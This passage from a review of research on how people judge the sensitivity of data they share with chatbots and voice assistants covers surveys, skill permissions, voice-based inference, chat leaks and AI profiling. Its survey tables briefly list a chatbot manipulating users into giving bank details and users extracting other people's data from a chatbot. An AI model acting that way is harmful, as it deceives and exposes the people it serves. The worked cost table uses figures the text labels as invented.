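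This seems odd at first, because most people give their phone number to couriers and tradespeople without much thought but would not tell them about a diagnosis. In the general surveys, contact details ranked level with medical data or close to it.

People may be trying to separate the facts they share from their names. A chatbot can discuss depression without knowing who is depressed, so a person who withholds their name may feel that sharing other details is harmless. Some of the British respondents said they deliberately replaced names and email addresses with placeholders before sending a message.

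Holding back data protects people less than they may think. As Malki and colleagues note, most chatbots require an email address to open an account, and few of their respondents had signed up with an anonymous one. The provider can therefore often link even a carefully edited message to a person.

People were much less protective of facts they share with millions of others. Only 14.6% of the American respondents hesitated to share their age, 12.4% their race and 11.2% their gender. In Britain, 9.5% ruled out sharing such demographic information. People rated these facts one at a time, though a few of them together can identify a person.

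### Location and browsing history

Tracking data is the largest gap in the evidence. Malki and colleagues had GPS location in their preparatory list but not in their final questions. Gumusel and colleagues left it out. They asked about "computer information", which 80.9% hesitated to share, but their examples were a device ID, an IP address and a password. Many people may have ticked the box because of the password.

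Tran and colleagues asked about two kinds of tracking data, and respondents considered location history much more sensitive than browsing history. A record of where someone has been over time was highly sensitive to 65% of respondents and sensitive to another 33%. A record of websites visited was highly sensitive to 22% and sensitive to another 62%.

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a survey of 906 UK adults who used chatbots at least weekly, drawn from a broadly representative sample of 3,270 screened in the summer of 2024. Of the 601 who used chatbots at work, more than 92% said they had never shared bank accounts, passwords or passport numbers with them there, but only about half said they had never shared "location and time".

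The two teams asked about different items, so this result does not necessarily contradict the American one. Someone who asks a chatbot for a restaurant in Leeds on Friday evening shares a location and a time. A log of everywhere they went that month reveals far more, including where they sleep and which clinics they visit. People rarely type such a log into a chat. It reaches an assistant through a phone or a connected account, and neither team asked about that in these items.

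### Friends, family and photographs

People hold back information about their relationships more than information about their own tastes. This shows up in all three surveys, although no category in the table covers it:

- In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 57% called information about who their friends are and what they like highly sensitive, against 6% for their own media preferences.
- In the survey by Gumusel and colleagues, 35.3% hesitated over a favourite family member and 30.5% over a favourite friend, against 8.3% for a favourite film.
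- In the survey by Malki and colleagues, 32.7% ruled out sharing information about their personal life and relationships, against 5.7% for their personality and interests.

The agreement holds only if the American figures for favourites are read as hesitation. Under the published reading, people would share their favourite family members more readily than any other favourite.

In terms of contextual integrity, the data is now about someone other than the user. A user who tells a chatbot about a sister's divorce may be sharing something she told them in confidence. None of the researchers asked whether this was why people held such data back. People could also be protecting themselves, because the name of a relative or a teacher can be the answer to a security question.

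Photographs were the second most guarded item in the British survey. When asked about pictures "of you or people you know", 69.7% of respondents were not at all willing to share them and nobody was very willing. The item combines pictures of the user with pictures of other people, so the answers can't show whose privacy respondents were protecting.

### Beliefs and sexual orientation

Many of the types of data that European law gives special protection ranked low in sensitivity among chatbot users, as they did in the general surveys. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 70% of respondents rated political views as not sensitive, a higher share than for any other item, and 12% rated religious views as highly sensitive. In Britain, 16.6% of respondents ruled out sharing their religion or political affiliation, and 14.2% ruled out sharing their sexual orientation.

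Averages like these could conceal strong feelings among minorities. The survey by Gumusel and colleagues allows a rough check. Of its 267 respondents, 92 described their sexual orientation as something other than heterosexual, and 18.7% of all respondents, about 50 people, hesitated to share their orientation. Even if all of those 50 belonged to the group of 92, which has the most reason to worry, more than 40 others in the group would still not have counted their orientation among the facts they most wanted to keep from a chatbot.

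The check is limited because people who volunteer for a survey that asks about their sexual orientation may be more open about it than others, and because all the respondents live in the United States. The answers could be very different in a country that punishes homosexuality.

Opinions also differed widely in the British sample. Sexual orientation had the largest share of "very willing" answers of any item, at 21.8%, slightly ahead of personality and interests. Women and people over 35 were less willing to share their sexual orientation.

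### Chat records and inboxes

A record of someone's conversations with a chatbot can contain every kind of data discussed so far. Tran and colleagues found that 22% of their respondents called such a record highly sensitive and another 60% called it sensitive. Ratings for browsing history were almost the same, and the difference was not statistically significant. Many more respondents called text messages (68%) and phone calls (57%) highly sensitive.

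The rating for emails is harder to explain. Only 7% called the content of their emails highly sensitive and 59% called it not sensitive, which puts emails slightly below social media posts, many of which are public. Yet the same people strongly objected to letting a chatbot into their email. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral, their average willingness to give access in return for more personalised answers was:

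| Access to | For personalised answers | For a premium subscription worth $200 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot history | 62.9 | 61.1 |
| Search history | 34.9 | 36.8 |
| Device | 21.4 | 26.7 |
| Email | 16.6 | 24.7 |

The subscription hardly changed the order. The researchers added these questions late and had not preregistered them, so they regard the results as less firmly tested. However, the averages for email and devices are so far below neutral that chance is very unlikely to explain them.

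A mistake in the chart's labels could explain the low sensitivity rating, and someone could check this against the researchers' published data. But the two answers are also compatible. People may think of a typical email as a newsletter or a delivery notice, which they wouldn't mind a stranger reading. Access to an inbox exposes every email, including bank statements, test results, messages from other people and password-reset links for other accounts.

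## What do people think of the data voice assistants hear and record?

People who talk to a voice assistant can't reread their words and take out details before sending them, as they can when typing to a chatbot. A recording also captures how they sound, when they spoke and who else was in the room. Most research on how people feel about this dates from 2019 to 2022, when voice assistants mainly carried out short commands. Researchers have only begun to study newer assistants, which run on large language models and can hold long conversations.

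### How a spoken request becomes an answer

Edu, Ferrer-Aran and colleagues (2021), in *SkillVet*, described how Amazon's Alexa handled a request in 2020:

1. The microphone stays on while software listens for the wake word, such as "Alexa".
2. When the software detects the word, the speaker starts recording and sends the audio to Amazon's servers.
3. Programs there process the speech and work out what the person wants.
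4. Alexa passes the request to the "skill" that fits it best. A skill is a voice app, usually made by another company.
5. The skill produces an answer, and the speaker reads it aloud.

Smart speakers sometimes record when nobody meant to address them. In *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019) played owners their own stored recordings, and the owners judged more than a tenth to be unintentional. Some contained only noise or sound from the television. One owner had a friend named Alexa, whose visits kept setting off the speaker.

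Unlike a phone app, an Alexa skill runs entirely on Amazon's servers or the developer's, so outsiders cannot inspect its code. People who say "Alexa, open Cat Facts" know what they are sending but, in the terms of contextual integrity, may not know the recipient. In July 2020, Edu and colleagues found 171 skills with that name in the English-speaking stores.

### Two ways for a skill to get personal data

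A skill can request permission to read data from the user's Amazon account, such as their name, address, email address, phone number or location. The user grants permission in an app or on the skill store's website before using the skill.

A skill can also ask for personal data aloud. A pizza skill might ask, "What's your phone number?", and the answer goes to the developer as part of the conversation. Alexa's permission system controls access to the account, so it does not apply to what the user says. Edu and colleagues found skills that collected data this way, and others that avoided the permission system by having users link an account from another service.

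The account data they list are all identifying data or location. A skill can therefore get a user's diagnosis or budget only by asking, inferring it or using a linked account, and the permission system does not protect the kinds of data people guard most after card numbers and contact details.

Permissions don't guarantee good practice either. Edu and colleagues collected 199,295 listings from Amazon's stores in 11 countries, covering 112,029 different skills, and checked whether each skill's privacy policy explained the permissions it requested. For example, if a skill requested an email address but its policy never mentioned one, they counted the link between the permission and the policy as broken. About 43% of the skills that requested permissions, and half of their developers, followed such bad practices. By the time the researchers submitted their paper, 13% of the problems they had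 reported no longer posed a threat.

Sabir and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work that found suspicious data collection in a lower share of skills, 21.7% of 65,000. The two shares are not comparable, because the 43% covers only skills that requested account data and excludes any that only asked questions aloud.

### What owners thought of their stored recordings

In February 2019, Malkin and colleagues surveyed 116 Americans who owned an Amazon or Google speaker. A browser extension fetched each person's stored recordings and played five random ones during the survey, so respondents were judging things that they or someone in their home had said. The researchers never received the audio.

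Amazon and Google kept recordings indefinitely at the time, but only 48% of owners knew this. Another 41% believed the companies kept them for a limited time, and 56% did not know they could look through their own recordings.

Most recordings didn't worry their owners, who would have deleted only 26% of them. One respondent said that anyone who went through them would "get bored to death". But owners objected to some uses of the same recordings:

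| What the company does with a recording | Share of recordings for which owners found this unacceptable |
|---|---|
| A computer program checks quality | 15.3% |
| An employee checks quality | 31.3% |
| The company keeps it forever | 47.4% |
| The company uses it for its own promotional offers | 48.7% |
| Other companies use it to provide extra features | 49.7% |
| Other companies use it for promotional offers | 64.6% |

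Amazon employees were already transcribing some users' commands to check Alexa's accuracy, but the public did not know this when the survey ran.

Malkin and colleagues also asked 103 of the owners an open-ended question about which recordings they would want a filter to remove automatically. Of these, 11.7% mentioned financial topics, 9.7% personal identifiers, 8.7% locations and 6.8% medical subjects. The order is similar to that in the general surveys, but it could easily be chance because the gap between first and last is only five people. More people mentioned children (15.5%) than any of these four. As with chatbots, people were more protective of data about those close to them than of their own.

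*Understanding and Improving Usability of Data Dashboards for Simplified Privacy Control* (Sharma and Mondal, 2021) reports a similar study, run in September 2020 with 80 Americans who used Google Assistant on Android phones. For 17.7% of the items they saw, respondents felt uncomfortable about Google having the data, with little difference between audio clips (18.1%) and transcripts (17.0%). The researchers had also sorted the items by content into classes they expected to be sensitive and classes for comparison, but discomfort did not differ significantly between the classes.

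These mild reactions apply to the requests people chose to make, which were mostly for things like music, timers and the weather. Someone who never mentions money to a speaker has no recordings about money to object to. Nearly 8% of Malkin and colleagues' respondents had switched off the microphone or unplugged the speaker to protect their privacy, sometimes before a private conversation. The results therefore don't necessarily contradict the chatbot surveys, in which the topic mattered more.

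### What many small requests add up to

Gómez Ortega, Bourgeois and Kortuem (2023), in *What is Sensitive About (Sensitive) Data?*, suspected that people called their recordings harmless because they had only considered them one at a time. In 2022, 22 Google Assistant users in the European Union and South America donated their stored records to the Delft University of Technology team, more than 8,000 in all. The average request was 4.4 words long. The researchers interviewed 17 of the donors and showed each of them their own data in three forms:

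- **Single interactions**, as audio clips with transcripts. These included everyday requests and, where there were any, recordings the assistant had made by accident.
- **Patterns**, as charts of what the person asked for at each hour of the day and on each day of the week.
- **Inferences**, meaning facts someone could work out from many requests together, such as when the person was at home.

Donors rated each form of data from −2 (completely sensitive) to +2 (completely not sensitive). On average, they rated everyday requests (0.79) and joke requests (1.21) as not very sensitive, and accidental recordings (−0.45), patterns (−0.25) and inferences (−0.58) as somewhat sensitive.

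Sixteen of the 17 donors reached what the researchers call a tipping point, when data that had seemed innocent suddenly felt sensitive or intimate. Eight reached it when they saw the patterns and inferences. One said that "if you put it all together it paints quite a picture". Another realised that the log might reveal his and his partner's sex life, because they turned the lights on and off before and after sex. The other eight reached it earlier, for example on hearing the first clip or an accidental recording.

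The averages are only a rough guide because the study had just seventeen volunteers, and they may have sensed that they were supposed to become more worried as the interviews moved from single requests to patterns to inferences. Still, their reasons were specific and came from their own data. A log of when lights were switched on and off is tracking data, even though no single entry looks like it, and most people have never seen their own requests laid out this way.

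### Assistants that listen all the time

If people are relaxed about commands because they choose them, an assistant that listens continuously should worry them more. *Investigating Users’ Preferences and Expectations for Always-Listening Voice Assistants* (Tabassum, Kosiński and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 178 Americans in January 2019. No such product was on sale, so each participant listened to a real two-minute conversation from a linguistics archive and imagined being one of the speakers. Participants then suggested services the assistant could offer after hearing it, such as recommending a restaurant or adding an event to a calendar.

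Participants would have refused to let the assistant use the conversation for 47% of the services they had suggested. They would have shared part of it for 25% and all of it for 28%. About 30% of participants refused for every service, and 39% agreed for every one.

Participants rated conversations about health as significantly more sensitive than those about travel, shopping, or food and entertainment. They rated conversations about relationships and careers about as sensitive as those about health. The general surveys also rank medical data above lifestyle data. The researchers had no category for conversations about money, so the rank of financial data is unknown.

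People were less willing to share more sensitive conversations, but how useful they found the service and how comfortable they felt with it predicted their decision better than sensitivity did. The topic of the conversation made no significant difference, but the statistical model already accounted for sensitivity, which is the main way a topic would affect the decision. Smart speaker owners were more willing to share than non-owners.

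Participants judged strangers' conversations, which probably made it easier to agree. The researchers chose this design to protect privacy and because people might have withheld their own most sensitive conversations.

### What the sound of a voice reveals

A recording can give away facts the speaker never mentions. Kröger, Gellrich and colleagues (2022), in *Personal information inference from voice recordings*, reviewed earlier experiments and listed what software can estimate from a voice:

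- Age, with an average error of 4.7 years in one study.
- Mood, from changes in pitch and in the energy of the speech.
- Drunkenness, from slips, hesitations and rhythm, with up to 91% accuracy.
- Physical illness, from hoarseness, coughs and sniffles.
- Mental illness, from signs such as monotone speech.

The list also includes gender, geographical origin, tiredness and personality. Most of these results come from small groups or laboratory conditions, and background noise or a poor microphone can make the estimates inaccurate. Companies with millions of recordings may do better than academic researchers, but they rarely publish their methods.

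In June 2020, Kröger and colleagues surveyed 683 UK internet users, chosen to match the age and gender mix of adults up to 69. After watching a short video about what can be inferred from voice recordings, participants reported how much they had already known. Only 18.7% had been at least somewhat aware that a voice can reveal physical or mental health, compared with 48.2% for gender and age. Most had never (42.5%) or rarely (28.4%) thought about the issue. Professional experience raised awareness only a little. Even among people with a lot of experience in computer science, about half reported little or no awareness on average. Because people answered after watching the video, some may have overstated what they knew before, so real awareness could be lower.

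Once people knew, 60.8% said they would be quite or very concerned if a company inferred their mental health from recordings without telling them, compared with 31.3% for gender and age. Similarly, people typing to a chatbot hold back a diagnosis more than their age. Holding back information is harder with a voice assistant, because speaking reveals how a person sounds.

The researchers asked roughly half the sample, before and after the video, how interested they were in using a voice assistant. Among the 151 who were at least moderately interested before the video, average interest fell from 3.97 to 3.20 on a five-point scale. Part of that fall would probably have happened without the video, because people selected for a high first answer tend to give a lower one the second time. Interest was only very slightly lower among people who answered after the video than among a separate group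 who answered before it.

Few outsiders can tell which of these inferences companies draw. *Echoes of Privacy* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a Northeastern University study, reports 1,171 experiments with nearly 25,000 queries. The researchers created accounts for invented users with different interests, asked the assistants questions and checked which labels the companies attached to each account. Google assigned labels for traits such as relationship status, but some were wrong and some appeared before the user had asked anything. Amazon's labels mostly followed shopping requests. Apple showed no sign of using Siri requests for profiling. The invented users differed in what they asked about, so the results concern profiling from words and don't show whether any company analyses the sound of a voice.

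### Do people mind the sound or the words?

Companies could avoid drawing inferences from the sound of a recording by keeping only a transcript. Early evidence suggested that this would make little difference to users. Malkin and colleagues asked owners about each use of a recording twice, once for the audio and once for the transcript alone, and got nearly identical answers. Sharma and Mondal's figures for audio clips and transcripts were also close.

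*Voice Profiles vs. Text Transcripts, Do Data Modality Layers in Voice Recordings* (2025) separates a recording into a transcript of the words and a profile of the voice. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three scenarios in which Alexa personalised its service using voice recordings, voice profiles with transcripts, or transcripts alone. People saw less privacy risk when Alexa used only transcripts. They also distinguished voice data from other personal information, and those who considered voice data more sensitive also considered it riskier.

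The wording probably explains the disagreement. Few people who hear themselves asking for a song will think about what their voice reveals, so the audio seems to reveal nothing more than the text. People who read a scenario that mentions a "voice profile" learn that the company is keeping something besides their words, which most would not have thought of themselves, as Kröger and colleagues' survey showed.

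### Comfort with assistants that hold a conversation

Large language models have increased how much a voice assistant hears in one sitting. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, published in November 2026, 80 people aged 65 to 80 talked to a tablet assistant called ARC over three days. ARC ran on an OpenAI model that takes in speech and replies in speech. Sessions averaged 19 turns and six minutes, while a typical request in the Delft data was 4.4 words long. ARC asked about mood, memory, social life and the past, then wrote a summary of each session to use in later ones.

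The Delft donors were uneasy when a researcher combined their scattered requests into a picture of their lives. An assistant like ARC does this routinely, because it needs the picture to personalise its help. The older adults rated their comfort with this from 1 (very uncomfortable) to 7 (very comfortable), for seven types of data and three recipients:

| Type of data | Used by the assistant | Shared with clinicians | Shared with care partners | Average |
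|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic information | 5.84 | 5.76 | 6.06 | 5.89 |
| Activity over time | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.06 | 5.48 |
| Data from wearable devices | 5.50 | 5.60 | 5.25 | 5.45 |
| AI-written summaries | 5.58 | 5.50 | 5.06 | 5.38 |
| Chat history | 5.59 | 5.34 | 4.79 | 5.24 |
| Voice and audio recordings | 5.21 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 4.90 |
| Reminiscences | 5.04 | 4.14 | 4.59 | 4.59 |
| All types | 5.50 | 5.28 | 5.05 | |

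Participants were significantly less comfortable with audio recordings than with the chat history, although both could come from the same conversations, so the sound itself seems to matter to them. What they said also mattered, since they were least comfortable sharing their reminiscences, particularly with clinicians. Doctors rarely need a patient's life story, so this fits the pattern that people share data more readily when the recipient has a use for it.

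Every average is above 4, the middle of the scale, so participants were generally comfortable. But they may be unusually trusting, because they had volunteered to talk to a health assistant and knew that only the research team could see their data, which isn't true of a commercial product. Nearly nine in ten had used ChatGPT before. Timing may also partly explain why they were more comfortable with the assistant than with people. They rated sharing data with clinicians and care partners on the second day and the assistant's use of their data on the third, when they knew the assistant better. The researchers did not ask about money.

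Tabassum and colleagues' participants had to imagine an assistant that could make purchases or send messages for them. They rated those services as more useful than general information, although they were less comfortable letting it make appointments. Some agents can now do these things, but none of the voice studies here covers an agent with access to its user's accounts.

### Is voice a sixth kind of data?

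The five categories sort data by subject, but a recording can be about any subject. A card number read aloud is still a financial credential, and a question about a rash is still medical data. Counting both as "voice data" would be confusing because people feel so differently about them.

The sound of a recording can identify the speaker and may hint at their health, so even a spoken request for the weather forecast carries identifying data, and possibly medical data, that a typed request lacks. Gómez Ortega and colleagues note that European law treats a voice as special category data when a company uses it to identify someone. The time of each request adds tracking data, as the Delft donors discovered. Recordings may also include other people's voices in the background.

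Voice is therefore better understood as a way of conveying the other five kinds of data, and a recording is at least as sensitive as its transcript. The experiment with voice profiles supports this, since people saw less risk once Alexa used only the words. People also distinguished voice data from other personal information, which is the best argument for a separate category. But that distinction could reflect the extra facts a voice reveals, which the existing categories already cover.

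The carrier view also explains why ratings of voice recordings vary so much between studies. Smart speaker owners who had just heard themselves setting a timer saw little in the recordings that needed protecting, while older adults who had spent three days discussing their mood and their past were less comfortable with audio than with almost any other type of data.

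## What harm do people fear from a leak, and how does it compare with the harm leaks do?

Ratings of sensitivity and comfort show which data people would rather keep private, but not what they think would happen if it leaked. Two surveys come closer to measuring that. In one, people rated how much they would worry if a chatbot company had each type of data. In the other, chatbot users rated how concerning they found each of ten things that could go wrong.

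### Worry about what a chatbot company knows

Zufferey and colleagues surveyed 422 people in several countries, about a third of them in the UK and nearly a quarter in South Africa. 138 used only online services such as ChatGPT ("service users"), 163 ran a language model on their own computer, most of whom also used an online service ("local users"), and 121 did not use chatbots. Everyone rated how worried they would be if a chatbot service had access to each of 20 types of data, on a five-point scale from "not worried at all" to "extremely worried". The table shows the share who were at least moderately worried.

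| Type of data | Service users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Account credentials (user name, password) | over 90% | over 90% |
| Personal identifiers (name, ID number, email, phone) | over 90% | over 90% |
| Location and mobility | 75% | 86% |
| Wealth (salary, savings, land) | 74% | 86% |
| Family life and relationships | 57% | 67% |
| Sexual and dating activities | 55% | 74% |
| Criminal records | 55% | 50% |
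| Mental health | 50% | 73% |
| Physical health | 49% | 74% |
| Mental state and personality | 43% | 70% |
| Job and education | 36% | 47% |
| Alcohol, smoking and drugs | 35% | 55% |
| Political views | 35% | 38% |
| Lifestyle and habits | 33% | 55% |
| Physical traits | 31% | 60% |
| Ethnicity and citizenship | 25% | 44% |
| Age | 25% | 41% |
| Sexual orientation | 20% | 33% |
| Religion | 19% | 27% |
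| Gender | 12% | 23% |

People worried much more about credentials and identifiers than about any other data on the list, and the gap was larger at the highest level of worry. Among service users, 76% were extremely worried about credentials and 63% about identifiers, compared with 30% for location and 29% for wealth. The list did not include card or bank account numbers, so logins are the closest match to financial credentials.

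Location, which two of the three chatbot surveys in the earlier comparison didn't ask about, came third. Wealth ranked far higher here than income did in the American survey by Gumusel and colleagues, perhaps because respondents here rated each type of data separately instead of ticking types on a list that included Social Security numbers.

Three-quarters of non-users were at least moderately worried about a chatbot service having physical health data, compared with about half of service users and slightly fewer local users (48%). Non-users were also more worried than users about data on mental health, lifestyle, sex and drinking, but about as worried as users about credentials.

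Worried people may avoid chatbots, or using one may make people worry less. The survey can't separate these explanations because it took place at a single point in time. But 65% of non-users said they didn't use chatbots because they had no need or opportunity, and only about 10% mentioned a lack of trust, which counts against the idea that privacy worries keep many people away.

Worrying that a company has your data is also slightly different from fearing a leak. When 258 users said what would make them stop using chatbots, 53% gave privacy reasons, and some of them mentioned leaks or the sale of their data. Their worry about a chatbot service may partly be about who else might get their data.

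### Ten things that could go wrong

Malki and colleagues asked the British chatbot users in their survey about ten scenarios. For each one, respondents said whether they had heard of it, whether they thought it was possible, and how concerned they were on a five-point scale. In the table, "concerned" means they chose one of the top two points.

| Scenario | Concerned | Very concerned | Thought it possible | Had heard of it |
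|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack puts chats, names and email addresses on the internet | 63.0% | 27.5% | 93.8% | 51.7% |
| Predictions from budgeting chats are sold and affect a credit score | 59.2% | 30.8% | 79.6% | 19.9% |
| Insights from health chats are sold to advertisers | 51.7% | 19.9% | 91.9% | 39.3% |
| A chatbot manipulates a user into sharing bank details | 51.7% | 32.7% | 64.0% | 21.3% |
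| A browser extension leaks the user's prompts | 45.0% | 22.7% | 89.1% | 25.1% |
| A skilled user makes the chatbot output other people's data | 42.1% | 20.9% | 68.2% | 26.5% |
| Data remain in the model after the original is deleted | 30.4% | 9.5% | 98.1% | 51.7% |
| The authorities use a chat history as evidence | 29.4% | 14.7% | 93.4% | 46.4% |
| The company's staff read a chat history | 25.2% | 10.0% | 91.0% | 39.8% |
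| The company trains its models on chats | 9.0% | 1.9% | 99.1% | 75.8% |

The leak ranks first by the share of respondents who chose either of the top two points on the scale, but the bank details trick ranks first by the share who chose "very concerned". Nearly everyone was somewhat concerned about the leak, and the most common answer was the second-highest point. Answers about the trick were split between the two ends of the scale, probably because many respondents didn't believe a chatbot could do it, while those who did could imagine their bank account being emptied.

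Counting the top two points of the scale favours harms that most people find believable, while counting only the top point favours harms that would be severe for the person imagining them. The average rating on the five-point scale is highest for the leak, at 3.74, followed by financial profiling at 3.66, health advertising at 3.40 and the trick at 3.33.

People aged 18 to 24 and those whose education ended at school were more concerned about the trick than others. Malki and colleagues suggest that these groups may have less money to fall back on. If so, worry depends partly on how well a person could absorb the loss, which a sample average does not show.

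Respondents were much less bothered by staff or the police reading their chats than by companies reusing them to make money. Part of that difference may come from the wording. The financial scenario ends with damage to someone's credit score, while the training scenario ends with a better AI model and mentions no harm. Few people had heard of the financial scenario before, so many were probably reacting to a consequence the researchers had just described.

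### How chat data have got out

Most real exposures have taken less skill than the cyberattack in the survey. In August 2024, researchers at Cybernews found that WotNot, an Indian company that builds chatbots for other businesses, had left 346,381 files in online storage that anyone could open. The files included scans of passports, medical records, CVs and travel plans (Cluley, 2024, *AI chatbot startup WotNot leaks 346,000 files, including passports and medical records*). SC Media reports that WotNot did not fix the problem until November. Tran and colleagues describe the files as private chat logs, but the news reports describe documents. Someone who would never type a passport number into a chat may still upload a scan when a business's chatbot asks for one.

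In the summer of 2025, users' ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google search results. These users had created a link to share a chat and then ticked an option that let search engines find it. Fortune (2025) reported over 4,500 indexed chats, while CPO Magazine reported more than 100,000. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls chat sharing tool after Google search privacy scare* (2025), the chats included mental health disclosures, confessions of crime and evaluations of job applicants. OpenAI withdrew the option, which it called a "short-lived experiment" (Morris, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*, 2025). Chats with Grok, xAI's chatbot, also appeared in search results.

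The largest exposure of the group involved Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes people's questions on to other companies' language models. An independent security researcher told 404 Media that a misconfigured database had given him access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The database held their complete chat histories, with the time of each chat.

A company can also hand over chats deliberately. Character.AI users held role-playing conversations with invented characters, sometimes over months, and the company kept every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its data up for auction, including chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts. The $10 million bid pending in November came from a company formed a day earlier and set no privacy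 limits on the buyer, according to Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026).

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale (Giella (2026), in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). They argued that Character.AI had promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). In early December, a buyer won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval, according to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Character.AI says that the service will continue and that user data will move with it, except the accounts and data of under-18s. Conversations in which adults confided in a character would therefore pass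 to a new company without any theft.

Each of these events exposed everything in the folder, database or chat together, regardless of how sensitive people consider each type of data. If someone withholds their card number but discusses their health, a leak of their chats will mostly reveal health information. The reports describe what outsiders could have read, but it is much harder to establish who copied the data and what they did with it.

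### What happens to people afterwards

Four questions help to compare harms: how likely misuse is, how much it costs, who pays, and whether anyone can undo it.

Harm is easiest to measure for financial credentials because officials count the losses. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated from its 2021 survey that 23.9 million people, about 9% of US residents aged 16 or over, had been victims of identity theft in the previous year. Most incidents involved an existing account, such as a credit card or bank account. Losses totaled $16.4 billion, an average of roughly $690 per victim, though many victims lost nothing. These figures cover theft by any route, and do not show how much of it began with a leak from an AI assistant or any other source.

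Much of this harm can be reversed. A bank can cancel and replace a card within days, and US law limits a credit card holder's liability for fraudulent charges to $50. Debit cards are riskier because the protection shrinks the longer the owner takes to report the theft. A bank login is riskier still, since it may let a thief see statements and addresses and move money. People tricked into making a payment themselves often have a weaker claim to a refund, so the scenario that most alarmed the British respondents is also one of the harder ones to put right.

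The harm from leaked identifying data depends on which data leak and whose they are. A thief who has a Social Security number and a date of birth can open new accounts in the victim's name, and the victim may not notice for months. The number is also very hard to change. A leaked email address mostly brings spam. A leaked home address does little harm to most people but can endanger someone hiding from a violent former partner.

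Medical data are less useful to an ordinary thief, so misuse is probably rarer, but it can be far worse when it happens, and patients cannot replace their medical history. In October 2020, a blackmailer published therapy notes from Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, and wrote to patients individually to demand money. Medical information is also traded commercially, with less publicity. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, describe a broker called Datamaster that collected the names and contact details of millions of people with specific medical conditions without authorisation.

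In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Gravy Analytics, which had sold people's location data even where they had not consented. The data came from about a billion devices and included visits to medical offices and places of worship. In 2025, hackers stole terabytes of the company's location data, gathered from apps that included Tinder and several pregnancy trackers. Most people in those files will probably never suffer a harm they can trace to the theft, but a few may be seriously harmed. In 2021, a senior official at the US Catholic bishops' conference resigned after a Catholic news site used phone location data to report on his visits to gay bars.

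Financial behaviour data fall between the two extremes. A list of debts or savings lets a fraudster choose whom to approach and what story to tell. A lender could also use it to refuse credit, and the person may never learn why. Lifestyle data, such as taste in music, do the least damage on their own, and I know of no official count of crimes that began with a leak of such data.

 Their main risk comes from what someone can work out by combining them.

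### A worked comparison

The figures in this table are all invented answers to the four questions. The loss includes stolen cash and a rough money value for distress and lost work.

| Invented figures | Card number | Diagnosis | A year of location history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of misuse within a year of the leak | 5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Loss when someone misuses it | $1,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
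| Share of the loss that the person bears | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Average loss per leaked record, whoever pays | $50 | $40 | $30 |
| Average loss to the person | $5 | $40 | $30 |

The average loss from a leak is the chance of misuse multiplied by the loss when misuse happens. For the card number, that is 5% of $1,000, or $50. The bank absorbs nine-tenths of it, leaving the owner with $5. The card number is therefore the most harmful of the three leaks when everyone's losses are counted, but by far the least harmful to the owner.

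The gap grows over time because a leaked card number becomes worthless once the bank replaces the card, while a diagnosis stays true. If the yearly risk from a leaked diagnosis stayed the same for ten years, the average loss would grow to about $400.

The result depends heavily on the chance of misuse, the figure researchers know least about. If one leaked diagnosis in 4,000 led to harm, rather than one in 500, the average loss per person would fall to $5, the same as for the card. The averages also don't show how unevenly the harm is spread. Out of 10,000 people in each leak, 500 would have their card misused, 20 would be harmed by the leak of their diagnosis, and 10 would lose $30,000 each because of their location history.

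### What AI can work out from ordinary data

People rate the sensitivity of a type of data by what it shows directly. Software can combine it with other data to reveal something they would have rated as much more sensitive, just as the sound of a voice can reveal an illness. Two studies from 2026 measured how well language models make such inferences.

Radway and colleagues built a phone app called PRIVA-SEE and recruited 465 people in the US to install it. With permission, the app read up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, the phone's current location, and ten photos that it selected as likely to be revealing. Openly available language models then drew conclusions about the owner, and a further step picked the five conclusions that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate. This took under three minutes on average. Participants then rated the results.

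They called 48.8% of the inferences completely accurate and another 16.7% somewhat accurate. About a quarter of all inferences concerned location, 17.4% finances, 11.3% relationships and 8.5% medical conditions. One inference correctly named a participant's attention deficit disorder and the drug they took for it. Another gave the number of a car insurance policy. Some of the clues were mundane, such as the names of organisations in a contact list, which suggested that one user was a Mormon. Many inferences also concerned other people, such as a partner or a child, who had never given consent.

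The 48.8% accuracy is hard to interpret. The system showed only its five best guesses, and some would fit many people, such as one about a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income. The researchers compare their result with an earlier study in which data brokers were right 24.4% of the time about people's age and gender bracket, but that is a different task. But a company with more computing power, a full photo library and months of location history would probably do better than a university team with ten photos.

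Before and after using the app, participants rated how comfortable they would be letting a social media company see their photos, calendar, contacts and location. Comfort fell for all four, most for photos, and 52% said they would change how they grant permissions. Some may have exaggerated to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Participants were somewhat or very comfortable with 66% of the app's accurate inferences but only 27% of its extremely inaccurate ones. They often didn't mind a correct guess about something they considered public, such as their job, but a wrong guess could have consequences. One person whose income the system had overestimated worried about attracting burglars.

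Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, used an agent to collect facts about people from the public web, without access to their phones. The agent started with a person's name and affiliation and used each new fact to plan its next search. They first tested it on 30 computer scientists who had consented. Using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it collected an average of 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct, in about 21 minutes and for less than $3. Three doctoral students doing the same job by hand found 15 facts per person in about 18 minutes, all of them correct.

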